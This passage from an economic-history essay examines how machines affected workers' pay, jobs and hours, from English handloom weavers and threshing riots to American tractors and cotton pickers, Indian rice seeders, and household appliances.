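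Humphries and Schneider have the better argument about the invention of the machines, because Allen's point about hours does not affect the price of a pound of yarn. Allen had also earlier estimated that spinners' pay peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, just as the machines spread, but he left that figure out of his reply without explanation.

The two sides may be closer on how much a spinner stood to lose in a year. Allen's typical spinner would earn 8 pence a day for 100 days, or £3 6s 8d. Humphries and Schneider found lower pay but argued that many spinners worked as near to full time as they could. A farm labourer who worked all year at a shilling a day, a common wage at the time, earned about £15 10s, so a wife who earned as much as Allen's spinner raised the family's income by about a fifth. Muldrew thought spinning often provided more than a third of a poor family's income,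 which at these rates would have taken two or three spinners in the same house.

Pay also fell before the work disappeared. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* cites a 1788 calculation by Governor Pownall that a wool spinner walked 33 miles, stepping back and forth to her wheel, to earn 2s 8d. In the eastern counties, which the trade was leaving, rates fell from 7 or 8 pence a day to 4 pence over forty years.

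### The weavers' rise and fall

Handloom weavers gained from the same machines for a generation. Mills produced so much cheap yarn in the 1780s that manufacturers competed for people to weave it. Allen checked the weavers' earnings by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's other costs from the price of a piece of cloth, then multiplying the remainder by the number of pieces a good weaver could finish in a week. A Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage in 1768. Earnings jumped around 1780, at least for coarse cloth, then fell back to about a labourer's level. From the late 1790s they rose well above it and stayed there for most of the next twenty years.

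This is later than the golden age of 1780 to 1800 that Acemoglu and Johnson describe. The reports of weavers who earned 40 shillings for a four-day week probably describe the best years or the best weavers. But some weavers did do very well in the good years. Sydney Chapman's *Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) quotes a witness who told a parliamentary committee in 1834 that he could name forty or fifty former handloom weavers who had become men of capital. Two of them had been Provosts of Glasgow, the city's equivalent of mayor.

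The best figures for cotton weavers' pay come from the statistician George Wood, who compiled them around 1910. A shilling was 12 pence, and £1 was 240 pence.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Their weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | no figure | 60,000 | no figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 90,000 | 121 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 126,000 | 124 pence |
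| 1830 | about 240,000 | 75 pence | no figure | no figure |

Cotton grew from about 1% of British national output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% in 1811–13. Yet the average pay of cotton workers, in mills and at handlooms, fell from about 200 pence a week in 1806 to 108 in 1820. Factory wages hardly changed, and almost all of the fall came from the weavers. The Economist's point about food prices does not explain this fall, because these figures are money wages, not adjusted for prices.

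A parliamentary committee of 1835 estimated how much food a weaver's weekly earnings could buy. In 1797–1804, earnings of nearly 27 shillings would have paid for 100 pounds of flour, 142 pounds of oatmeal, 826 pounds of potatoes or 55 pounds of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–25 the average was 103 pounds. This measure is crude because potatoes account for most of the average, but calculations using modern price indexes also show a collapse in real pay. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that it fell to about a quarter of its peak.

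Weavers were paid by the piece, so they could make up part of the loss, but not all of it, by working longer. Allen assumes that a good weaver worked 47.5 hours a week and wove about 61 yards of a standard printing cloth, or just over two pieces. A weaver who made 240 pence a week therefore earned about 114 pence per piece, and one who made 99 pence earned about 47. At the lower rate, a weaver would have had to finish five pieces a week, working about 115 hours, to earn 240 pence. By the 1830s many reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, and still earned far less than before.

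Output varied from one weaver to another, so an average wage describes few of them exactly. Weavers were petitioning the government for help and may have exaggerated their poverty, although the Hammonds found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers. Choosing 1806 as the starting point also makes the fall in pay look steeper than it would from 1770, when weaving paid less than labouring. But by 1820 a weaver earned less than a factory worker, and weavers' pay kept falling for at least another ten years.

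The power loom came into use too slowly to explain the whole decline. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, 55,500 in 1829 and 100,000 in 1833. Chapman thought that they did not compete seriously with handlooms until 1812 at the earliest. Weavers had to keep stopping early models to dress the warp, coating the threads so that they could stand the strain. Inventors solved this in 1803 and 1804, but the loom still ran on when a thread broke. As late as 1819 the Manchester cotton spinner John Kennedy doubted that power looms saved enough labour to pay for the machinery and the engine.

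Before then, the weavers' main competitors were other weavers. A newcomer could learn the work quickly and needed little money to start, and the trade was already overcrowded when the boom ended. Many of the new employers were also short of money. One witness to the 1834 committee said that anyone who could get a winding machine, a warping mill and some yarn on credit could set up as a master. Such a man had to sell his cloth every week to keep going, so he took whatever price he could get, which lowered what other masters could pay.

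Allen argues that the golden age of handloom weaving helped to bring about the power loom. When weavers' pay was high, even a clumsy machine could cover its costs, so inventors could sell power looms earlier and spend less on developing them. Only a very good machine would be cheaper than a poorly paid weaver, so manufacturers had less reason to buy power looms once weavers' pay had collapsed. This may be one reason why handlooms lasted so long.

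Weavers could delay their replacement by accepting lower pay, as Leontief said of cutting a horse's oats, but only until the machines improved. According to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Power looms wove about 5% of Britain's cotton cloth around 1815 and 95% by about 1845.

### Why they stayed at the loom

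About as many people wove by hand in 1830 as in 1820, although pay had fallen by another quarter. The historian David Landes attributed this to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who valued their independence above better pay. Chapman also found that weavers disliked fixed hours and discipline, and that independent weavers looked down on those who wove by hand in an employer's shed.

Pride probably kept some handloom weavers at home, but most had no other work to go to, since the mills had few places for men and no other industry was booming. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that going back to farming was hard too, partly because landowners had enclosed much of the common land where poor families used to keep animals. Spinning, which might once have given a weaver's family some extra income, had already moved into the mills. The historian Duncan Bythell found that few people gave up handloom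 weaving until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s.

Some handloom weavers could still make cloth that power looms could not. In Bolton, which specialised in finer goods, 7,000 to 8,000 people wove by hand in 1834, while 733 worked on power looms. Machines were only beginning to produce the most delicate muslins. Weavers in such towns could reasonably hope that machines would not take over their kind of cloth, and for several years they would have been right.

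Almost none of this would have appeared in unemployment figures, had they existed. The spinners lost their work, but few people thought of them as unemployed because most were women who did several jobs over a year. The weavers kept their work but lost most of their pay. Handloom weaving is the most famous example of harm from machines, but before the 1830s it barely counts as technological unemployment if the term means only a loss of jobs.

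Around 1840, a government inquiry into the weavers' distress concluded that the kindest thing anyone could do for a weaver was to help him move into another trade, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. This was better advice than it would have been in 1815, because a weaver's son could now find work in a mill, on a railway or in one of the growing towns. But the weaver himself had often spent twenty years on falling pay, and following the advice meant starting again in middle age.

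## What happened to farm workers

Many Americans who left farming in the twentieth century ended up in better-paid work, which is why optimists cite them. But a labourer who leaves for higher factory pay is in a different position from one who has been replaced by a machine. Farm wages can help distinguish the two cases. If factories draw workers away, farmers have to pay more to keep the rest, and they buy machines because labour has become expensive. If the machines come first, farmers need fewer workers and wages fall. Both can happen at once, and people at the time often disagreed about which was happening.

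### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Before threshing machines spread, hand threshing provided up to half of an English labourer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury described a parish with 23 barns and no machines, where at least fifteen men could expect to thresh corn until May. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) estimates that a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one ten times. Women and boys could run the machines, so farmers often gave them the work that remained. The first machines were expensive and unreliable, but they became cheaper and better after about 1810, and more farmers bought them.

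The Captain Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. They took their name from the made-up signature on threatening letters to farmers. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The government sent in troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out few of them.

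The labourers had also suffered a poor harvest, many families had lost common land to enclosure, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Historians had long listed these causes but could not say how much each mattered.

Caprettini and Voth mapped threshing machines by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, mostly for farms that came with a machine. They added machines listed in a series of county farming surveys. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes where they found no machine and in 26.1% of those where they found one.

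This comparison could mislead in either direction. Parishes with machines might have been more unruly for some other reason. Farmers may also have avoided machines where they expected trouble, in which case the comparison would understate how much unrest machines caused. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many men looking to him for work that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough.

Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils, because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. The amount of clay in a parish thus affected how many machines it had, and neither farmers nor labourers could control the amount of clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The two groups had similar population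 densities, occupations, spending on poor relief and levels of unrest before 1830, but in 1830–32 the heavy-soil parishes had about half as many riots.

From this the researchers calculate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. Taken literally, that rate is too high, because the roughly 600 machines they found would have caused about 3,900 riots. Only about 3,000 took place, many of them in parishes with no known machine. Part of the explanation is that newspapers advertised few of the machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had an earlier advertisement that mentioned one. If each recorded machine stands for nine, the effect is about 0.7 riots per machine, but the implied total is still too high.

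The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could be as low as three riots per recorded machine. The soil may also have affected the riots in other ways, since a bad wheat harvest would have hurt the wheat districts most. Without the soil method, the same data give only about 0.4 riots per recorded machine, or a little over 200 riots in all, which is probably too few because so many machines are missing from the data. The machines helped cause the riots, but these figures can't show whether machines caused a tenth of the riots or most of them.

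The riots also depended on what other work was available. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves, those within about 74 kilometres of the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres and those farther away. In the nearer half, each recorded machine was associated with only a third as many extra riots as in the farther half, probably because a man who lost his winter threshing near a growing town could look for work there. Machines were also associated with more riots where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Families there without a common to graze a cow on probably had little to live on except wages. The researchers call both findings suggestive because they rest on simple correlations, since the soil method doesn't work on half the sample.

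They also report that winter unemployment in 1834 was 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment did not differ. The average winter rate in their data is 12.8%, so these figures are probably the differences between winter and summer rates. Either way, the machines left more people out of work in winter, and the towns offered an alternative mainly to those who lived nearby.

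### The tractor

American farm workers had longer to adjust. Companies sold the first petrol tractors in 1902, but according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, the share of farms with a tractor did not level off until about 1960, or later in the Deep South. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives the percentage of farms that had one.

| | 1920 | 1940 | 1959 | 1969 |
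|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.6 | 23.1 | 72.3 | 80.8 |
| Western Midwest (such as Iowa and Kansas) | 8.4 | 44.7 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Inner South (such as Alabama and Mississippi) | 0.5 | 3.6 | 47.2 | 70.7 |

Farming's share of American employment fell from 20% in 1930 to 6% in 1960, while output per hour of farm labour rose fourfold, according to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. Olmstead and Rhode estimated how much of the change was due to the tractor by adding the hours it saved in the fields to the hours farmers no longer spent looking after horses and mules. By 1960 the total was at least 3.44 billion hours a year, the work of about 1.7 million people, or just over a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

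This estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that a farm worker put in 2,000 hours a year, but most worked fewer, so the hours saved were equivalent to the work of more people. It also leaves out the labour saved by the combines and other harvesting machines that tractors pulled. Even with a generous estimate, though, much of the decline would still be due to other machines, better seed and fertiliser, and people leaving for reasons of their own.

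A farmer with a tractor could work more land, and many looked for more. In an Illinois survey of 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had added land, on average 120 acres. In the Dakotas 44% had done so, by an average of 139 acres. Much of that land must have come from neighbours who had sold their farms or stopped renting. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, and the average farm would have been 239 acres instead of 297.

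*What steam power and generative AI have in common* reports that the number of farms fell from more than 6.5 million in 1930 to just over 3 million in 1960, and that average farm size nearly tripled. Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply a smaller change, with nearly 4 million farms left in 1960 and the average farm about twice as large as in 1910.

Tractors could also ruin farmers who never bought one. At the peak in 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres. As their numbers fell, farmers used that land to grow food for people and other livestock, and Olmstead and Rhode think the extra supply helped push down farm prices between the wars. Small farmers who still ploughed with mules in the 1930s had to sell at those lower prices.

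There is also evidence that workers were leaving farms anyway. *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization* (Brownstone, 2024), a study of rice farming in India, cites research by the economists Manuelli and Seshadri, who found that tractors took over fifty years to spread largely because rural wages rose slowly. On this account, wages rose first, and farmers bought tractors once labour was expensive enough to make them worthwhile.

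Eisner (2019) tried to isolate the tractor's effect by comparing places whose crops suited it with places whose crops did not. For every ten farm residents in 1910 whom the tractor could have affected, four had left the farm by 1930 and five by 1940, while manufacturing employment grew by two jobs. Two jobs could have been enough for those five people, since they include children and others who did no paid work. The figures don't show whether the people who left the farms got those jobs.

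White writes that millions of people moved to the cities after the Second World War, while millions of others stayed in the countryside and took jobs off the farm. He estimates that the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955 without the tractor. But small market towns, especially on the Plains, almost disappeared as their customers left, so the tractor could also put shopkeepers out of business.

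Farmers who kept their farms have done well on the whole. The median farm household had an income of $95,418 in 2022, compared with $74,580 for all American households, and the median for large farms was over $500,000. The hired workers who still pick fruit and other delicate crops by hand are mostly poor. About 70% of hired crop workers were born abroad, and about half lack legal permission to work in the country.

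### The cotton picker

Machines replaced labour on Southern cotton farms later and much faster. For generations, families had planted, weeded and picked cotton as tenants or sharecroppers, who paid their rent with part of the crop. Many were Black, and segregation laws and the threat of violence gave them strong reasons to leave even without mechanisation. Millions of people stopped picking cotton in the two decades after the Second World War.

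People who lived through mechanisation disagreed about why workers left the farms. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a farm until the mechanical pickers came, recalled that "we was told to leave the farm". A tenant in Humphreys County, Mississippi, said that at first the machines left people the ends of the rows to pick, and later nothing. Planters in the same region told researchers in 1954 that the machines had not displaced anyone. Some growers did buy machines as insurance against a labour shortage, including between 75 and 100 South Carolina farmers who bought one in 1950 and went on picking by hand.

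An influential study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev supported the planters, attributing 79% of the decline in hand picking to better pay in factories and 21% to cheaper machines. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, doubted this because growers should have had to pay pickers more if factories were drawing them away. Instead, the piece rate for picking fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, twice as fast as the price of cotton.

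Grove and Heinicke estimated how several causes affected hand picking in twelve states over those years. They calculated the full cost of harvesting by each method, including what growers spent on recruiting, housing and transporting pickers. Their results depend heavily on how they treated yields, which rose by 81%. Heavier crops increased the need for pickers, an effect that Peterson and Kislev had left out. Because yields rose as machines got cheaper, ignoring this effect understates how much work the machines replaced.

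| Method | Share of the decline due to cheaper machines | Share due to higher pay outside farming |
|---|---|---|
| Grove and Heinicke's main model of supply and demand | 47% | 4% |
| Simpler direct estimate | 56% | none |
| Direct estimate, allowing for one-off shocks in each year | 65% | none |
| Peterson and Kislev's treatment of yields | 10% | 26% |

The last row repeats Peterson and Kislev's result on newer data. Higher pay has almost three times the effect of cheaper machines, but the two together explain only about a third of the decline. Grove and Heinicke have good reasons to prefer the other rows, since growers with more cotton to pick surely wanted more pickers. But they admit that problems with the data make the effect of outside wages hard to measure. In the direct estimates, higher factory pay is associated with slightly more hand picking, the opposite of the expected effect.

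Government policy also took away picking work. The Soil Bank, a federal programme, paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton in 1956–58 and 1964. In those years hand picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual. Falling cotton prices explain between 3% and 21% of the decline. Both causes reduced the work available, but a single split between push from machines and pull from better jobs leaves them out.

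The mechanical cotton picker spread from west to east because of regional differences in cost. In 1949, harvesting a pound of cotton in the western states cost 6.9 cents by machine and 13.1 cents by hand. In the southeast it cost 11.1 cents by machine and 10.7 cents by hand, so nearly all growers there kept picking by hand through the 1950s. In the Mississippi Delta the machine was already cheaper in 1949, but planters didn't finish switching to it until the 1960s.

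The delay was partly because growers still needed people to thin and weed the young cotton with hoes. A planter who dismissed his workers because he had a picker would have had nobody to hoe in the spring. When good weedkillers arrived in the late 1950s, he no longer needed them for hoeing or picking. Some planters also kept their workers but didn't replace those who left, as with the English bootmakers. The Hopson plantation in Clarksdale, Mississippi, picked its whole crop with experimental machines as early as 1944, while a 50,000-acre plantation in Arkansas waited until the late 1950s.

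The mechanical cotton picker probably explains less of Black Southerners' migration to the North than of the loss of work. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of their migration in the 1950s to the machine alone. Many people went north for better pay or to escape segregation, as they had before the picker existed. Many who lost picking work stayed where they were, while others moved to a nearby small town or left years later. Those who moved tended to be the people who could earn the most elsewhere. Grove and Heinicke point out that the old cotton belt still contains some of the worst rural poverty in America.

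The federal government paid for much of the mechanisation. Congress doubled spending on agricultural research in 1946, and government scientists helped to redesign cotton growing around the machine, from the shape of the plant to the chemicals that made it drop its leaves. Proposals to retrain displaced workers or help them move came to nothing. Grove and Heinicke cite research by the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, who argue that once planters no longer needed cheap labour, they had less reason to block civil rights and federal welfare programmes. If they are right, the mechanical picker may have helped Black Southerners in the long run by reducing planters' need for their labour.

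### When the workers left first

The cotton South also provides the best evidence of machines arriving after workers had left. In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes how the Red Cross set up refugee camps that held 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in the three worst-hit states. Local planters effectively ran many of the camps. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and some camps forced refugees to work for their food. The Red Cross agreed to send workers back to plantations whose owners applied for them.

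Many left for Chicago and other northern cities anyway. Hornbeck and Naidu studied 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, comparing flooded counties with others in the same state. Before the flood, the Black share of the population had changed at a similar rate in both. By 1930 it had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and it never recovered. White newcomers replaced most of those who left, so total population barely changed.

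The planters then bought machinery. By 1930 the flooded counties had replaced the equipment that the water had destroyed, and by 1940 they had much more of it than the other counties. Their farms also grew larger. Flooded counties had only 0.04 more tractors per farm than the others in 1940, but 0.17 more in 1954 and 0.62 more in 1970. Other changes in the South between 1927 and 1970 may account for some of the later difference, but Hornbeck and Naidu found no similar pattern in counties along other large southern rivers that had not flooded.

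The price of farmland suggests that cheap labour had not been holding these counties back and that planters were no better off without it. Prices did not jump after the flood, as they should have if buyers had expected mechanised farms to earn more. Planters had fought to keep their workers because the old system suited them. The workers' departure made machines worth buying, but landowners did not get a windfall from modern farming.

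In the South, whether workers left before or after farms mechanised seems to have changed over time. The historian Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade when other jobs pulled workers off the land and the 1950s as one when farmers pushed them off. As workers left, planters had more reason to mechanise, which in turn gave the remaining workers less reason to stay.

### Seeders in Indian rice villages

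Historians can only estimate what would have happened without the machines. In 2023 the economist Steven Brownstone tested this kind of change directly, in an experiment with the government of Telangana, a state in southern India. Rice farmers there hire teams of about ten women to transplant an acre of seedlings by hand, crouching in mud for hours. A drum seeder, a plastic device that costs about $65, drops seed in rows as a farmer rolls it across a damp, level field, so no transplanting is needed.

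Brownstone recruited 342 villages whose elected leaders were willing to promote the seeder, then randomly selected 205 of them to rent seeders to farmers at 250 rupees (about $3) a day, with training from government advisers. The other 137 villages carried on as before. Women in Telangana rarely work outside their own village, so each village is close to a separate labour market. This let Brownstone measure the effect on wages as well as on the farmers who used the seeder.

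Few farmers used a seeder. In the 2025 version of the paper, Brownstone reports that the share who did rose from 1% to 4%, and the area sown this way rose from 14 to 50 acres per village. Yet farmers in the villages with rentals hired 7% fewer women per acre. Pay for transplanting an acre fell by 6%, from about 5,780 to 5,440 rupees, according to ATAI's *Leveraging Local Governments to Support Rice Mechanization in India*. Harvests were as good as before, and profits per acre rose by 6 to 9%, depending on the version of the results.

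Farmers who did not use seeders also gained. They spent 7% less on hired labour because their neighbours were no longer competing with them for workers. Seedlings must be planted within a short period, and farmers used to outbid one another for teams on the busiest days. In *When is agricultural mechanization most effective for development?*, Brownstone explains that the typical daily wage did not change, but very high payments at peak times became rarer. Women who used to earn extra on those days earned less even if they worked as often as before.

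The women had little other work available, and only 2.5% of them worked outside their village in the main rice season. A government scheme offers manual work at about half the usual transplanting wage. Transplanters in villages with seeders wanted six more days of this work per fortnight than they could get, compared with four days elsewhere. Brownstone found no sign that they had moved into other jobs. Women lose much more work when a farmer gives up transplanting altogether. IFPRI's *Sowing change* (2025), a report on a larger sowing machine, estimates that the machine removes about 124 hours of women's work per acre, worth 3,720 rupees.

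The village leaders had expected no harm, because farmers kept complaining of a labour shortage. Wages for transplanting rice had risen by nearly 45% after inflation in ten years. Brownstone thinks this was mostly because irrigation had let farmers plant far more rice. Growers in the cotton South had complained of shortages too. In such a shortage, farmers can't find enough people at the wage they would like to pay, but workers may be earning more than they ever have.

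The experiment covers only about a year, and the women may find other work in time. Research in Brazil links labour-saving farm technology to the growth of industry over a longer period. Villages whose leaders didn't want the seeder stayed out of the study, so the results may not apply to them.

Lower wages also slow the adoption of machines. A farmer who can hire transplanters for 6% less saves less by renting a seeder, so the first farmers to adopt it make it less attractive to the next. In Brownstone's model, if pay fell less when farmers needed fewer workers, because more women could take other jobs, seeders would be used on 9.1% of the land instead of 3.4%. A government job scheme that absorbed half of the lost work would also raise the use of seeders by 30%, but the model assumes that those jobs produce nothing, so the country would gain less from them. Telangana has since made rural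 buses free for women, which may let more of them look for work beyond their own village.

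## Whether people worked fewer hours

Working hours in England rose for decades before they fell, so optimists and pessimists can each find a period that suits them when they argue over whether people had more free time before or after the machines came. Both tend to count paid work carefully but hardly count unpaid work.

### The peasant's 150 days

The popular claim that medieval peasants worked only about 150 days a year, far fewer than a modern office worker, relies largely on work by two researchers who have both given much higher estimates. Devereaux, in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVb*, traces nearly every version of the claim to Juliet Schor's *The Overworked American*, published in the early 1990s. Schor drew on a 1935 article by Nora Kenyon and an unpublished one by the economic historian Gregory Clark. She used Kenyon's figure of 120 days for one group of day labourers,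 but Kenyon estimated a normal year at 308 days. Devereaux could not get hold of Clark's article, but Clark has since argued for a year of 250 to 300 days.

Medieval records make it easy to underestimate how much people worked, because they often give only the days that a tenant owed on his lord's land or the days that one employer paid for. The same man might have spent the rest of the year doing unrecorded work on his own strips or on somebody else's farm.

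Devereaux prefers a Roman source. Columella, who wrote a guide to running large estates, counted 290 working days a year after allowing 45 for holidays and bad weather and 30 for rest after sowing. Medieval Christians had about 45 feast days and were also supposed to keep Sundays free, which leaves around 270. Peasants worked from sunrise to sunset but could stop for a chat or a midday sleep, so Devereaux assumes ten hours a day and estimates 2,500 to 3,000 hours a year. An American who works 260 eight-hour days puts in 2,080 hours.

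Columella was writing about slaves and hired men on big estates, which had enough land to keep them busy. A peasant might not have enough. Devereaux's smallest model family has a father and a 14-year-old son, who together can do 435 days of a grown man's work a year, enough to plant about 20 acres. Few peasants had that much land. Bare subsistence takes only about 9 acres of crops, or about 185 days of work at the same rate. They would probably have spent much of the remaining time farming rented land or working for wages, if they could find either. A peasant who found neither had more free days than Columella's labourers, but the lack of work made him poorer.

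### Counting the unpaid work

Those 2,500 to 3,000 hours cover only men's work on the farm. In *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVe*, Devereaux estimates that women work about 3,700 hours a year, or 310 twelve-hour days. For a family of four, he allows at least 40 hours a week for cooking, 14 for cleaning and laundry, 10 for carrying water and 7 for looking after a six-year-old. Women also spend about a month a year in the harvest fields, and they spin and weave in the time left.

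Even on this schedule, the mother and her small daughter make only 96% of the cloth the family needs to get by. Devereaux's total for household chores also seems to omit childcare by mistake. With childcare included, they would make only about three-quarters of what the family needs, unless the mother spun while she watched the child, as many surely did.

The figures for cooking and cleaning are the weakest part of the model. Devereaux bases them on a study of American homes in 1900, when most women no longer spun and had more time for the kitchen, and he warns that chores may have expanded to fill that time. A medieval cook who put everything in one pot may have needed far fewer than 40 hours a week. Devereaux also assumes a twelve-hour day with no rest or idle talk, and estimates that if women lost a fifth of their time to these, the family would have less than half the cloth it needed.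 Women in such households probably worked longer than men, but how much longer is unknown.

Nearly all of this was home production. The family grew its own food and made its own clothes, so a count of paid work alone would leave out most of what peasants did. The modern American's 2,080 hours are all paid, so a fair comparison has to add work done at home, which Ramey and Francis (2009) estimated. In 2005 men aged 25 to 54, including those without jobs, averaged about 37 hours a week of market work and 17 of home production, or 2,800 hours a year. That is within Devereaux's range for the male peasant. Women of the same age averaged 57 hours a week in total, or nearly 3,000 a year, about a fifth less than his estimate for the peasant's wife.

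Devereaux's figure for men omits jobs such as mending tools and buildings, so a peasant who had enough land probably worked longer than a modern man. But the gap is much smaller than in the usual comparison of 2,080 hours with 3,000.

### Longer years after 1760

Nobody in eighteenth-century England recorded how many hours most people worked. In *The Longest Years* (2001), the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated working hours from the records of criminal trials in London and the north. Witnesses testified about what they had seen and when, and they usually mentioned what they had been doing at the time. For example, a witness who saw a theft while unloading a cart at ten on a Tuesday morning provided one observation of someone at work.

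With enough observations, the share of witnesses at work gives the length of the average working day. In Voth's example, people sleep for eight hours and 45% of witnesses are at work during the other sixteen, so the average is 7 hours and 12 minutes, counting Sundays and holidays. Crimes cluster at certain hours, so he gave more weight to the hours with few reports.

| Year | Men's working hours a year | 95% range | Witnesses |
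|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 2,576 | 2,284–2,868 | 686 |
| 1800 | 3,328 | 3,060–3,596 | 817 |
| 1830 | 3,356 | 2,784–3,928 | 194 |

The estimated increase in annual working hours from 1760 to 1830 is 780, or 30%. Voth gives 23% as the most likely value, apparently because he divided by the later figure. Because there are so few witnesses for 1830, the true increase could be between 138 and 1,422 hours. The rise between 1760 and 1800 is more certain, and Voth found no clear change after that. A separate estimate for 1856 is 3,185 hours, so the English working year probably peaked in the early nineteenth century.

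Some of the extra time may have come from workmen giving up Saint Monday, the custom many of them had of taking Mondays off. A man who instead worked eleven hours every Monday would add 572 hours to his year, nearly three-quarters of Voth's increase. But Voth notes that other historians think the custom survived around Birmingham until after 1850, so it probably ended at different times in different places.

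Court records also over-represent people who were at work when they witnessed a crime, such as shopkeepers who caught thieves at the counter. Traders made up 22.7% of Voth's London witnesses in 1830 but only 12.9% of the city's workers in the 1841 census, so his estimates of working hours are probably too high. The increase he found between 1760 and 1830 is more reliable, because traders made up about the same share of witnesses in both years.

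Voth's figures give little evidence that factories lengthened the working year. When he split the witnesses by trade, men in manufacturing already worked about 3,600 hours a year in the mid-eighteenth century and slightly fewer in 1830. Hours rose in trade and services, from about 2,500 to 3,300, and perhaps in farming, though he had no more than 35 farming witnesses in any period. Most of his witnesses lived in London, however, so few can have worked in cotton mills.

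Voth's calculations suggest that people consumed more between 1760 and 1831 almost entirely because they worked more. Consumption per person grew by about 0.38% a year, or roughly 31% in all. After Voth subtracted the value of the lost free time, counting each hour as worth what an hour's pay could buy, growth was about 0.05% a year, or less than 4% over the whole period.

All of this applies only to men. In the same decades many country women were losing their spinning work, so a husband might have worked longer partly to replace his wife's lost earnings. The family's total hours may have risen much less than his.

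Handloom weavers had the most extreme change in hours. They reportedly worked four days a week before 1800 and six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. If the earlier days were twelve hours long, the week grew from 48 hours to between 84 and 96. This compares the weavers' best years with some of their worst, and nobody measured the hours in either period, though Acemoglu and Johnson cite Duncan Bythell's evidence that weavers worked harder as piece rates fell.

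Economic historians disagree about why hours rose. Jan de Vries has argued that households chose to work more so that they could buy new goods, in what he called an industrious revolution. This could explain the longer hours of a London tradesman whose income was rising, but not those of the weavers, who worked longer while their pay collapsed. The extra cloth they wove pushed the falling price of weaving down further. No weaver could prevent this by working less, since he would only have earned less.

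### Washing machines and housework

Housework was the next large block of labour that machines could shorten. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that in 1890 only 24% of American houses had running water and none had central heating. An average household carried about 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water around the home each year. In 1900, 98% of households washed their clothes on a scrubboard.

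The fall from 4 hours to 41 minutes for a load of washing comes from a study of twelve farm wives that the Rural Electrification Authority supervised in 1945–46. The published account describes only one of them in detail, a Mrs Verett. Her load weighed 38 pounds, and ironing it took another 4.5 hours before she had electricity and 1.75 hours afterwards. With the new equipment, she also walked about 660 feet during the work instead of 6,300.

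Mrs Verett already had a gas-powered washing machine when she took 4 hours to do the laundry, though writers often quote that figure as the time it took by hand. Her new equipment also included a dryer, an electric iron, a water system and a water heater. A woman who started with a scrubboard and a well would presumably have saved even more time.

Greenwood and colleagues report that the average household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975. They also note that the number of paid domestic servants fell over the same years, and suggest that appliances made servants less necessary.

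Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same machines. In *More Work for Mother* (1983) and the Invention & Technology article *Less Work For Mother?*, she argued that labour-saving devices had saved housewives very little time. Surveys from the 1910s onwards found that full-time housewives did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week, and this was still true around 1980. Only the number of small children made much difference to their hours. Wives with full-time jobs did about 35 hours.

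Part of Cowan's explanation is that the machines replaced other people's labour. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of American household servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. Cowan attributes the later, steeper fall to limits on immigration. Women who used to employ a maid now did the cleaning themselves with a vacuum cleaner. A 1918 General Electric advertisement compared its cleaner with a maid, promising that it would not quit, get drunk or ask for more money.

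The same happened with laundry. Many families, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a steam laundry. Once they owned a washing machine, it was cheaper for the wife to do the washing, since she wasn't paid. The washing machine therefore brought some work back into the home, whereas spinning machines had moved work out of it.

Standards of cleanliness also rose. Men stopped wearing detachable collars and cuffs, so somebody had to wash the whole shirt. Families changed their sheets and underwear more often. By the 1980s, Cowan writes, the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Mrs Verett's equipment cut her time per load by a factor of about three and a half, so a family that washed three and a half times as much would save no time. Housewives spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

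The car added driving to women's household work. Grocers, butchers and bakers used to deliver, and doctors came to the house. As more women learned to drive, these businesses could leave the travelling to their customers. In 1974 a time-use researcher estimated that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with under two hours a week in the 1920s.

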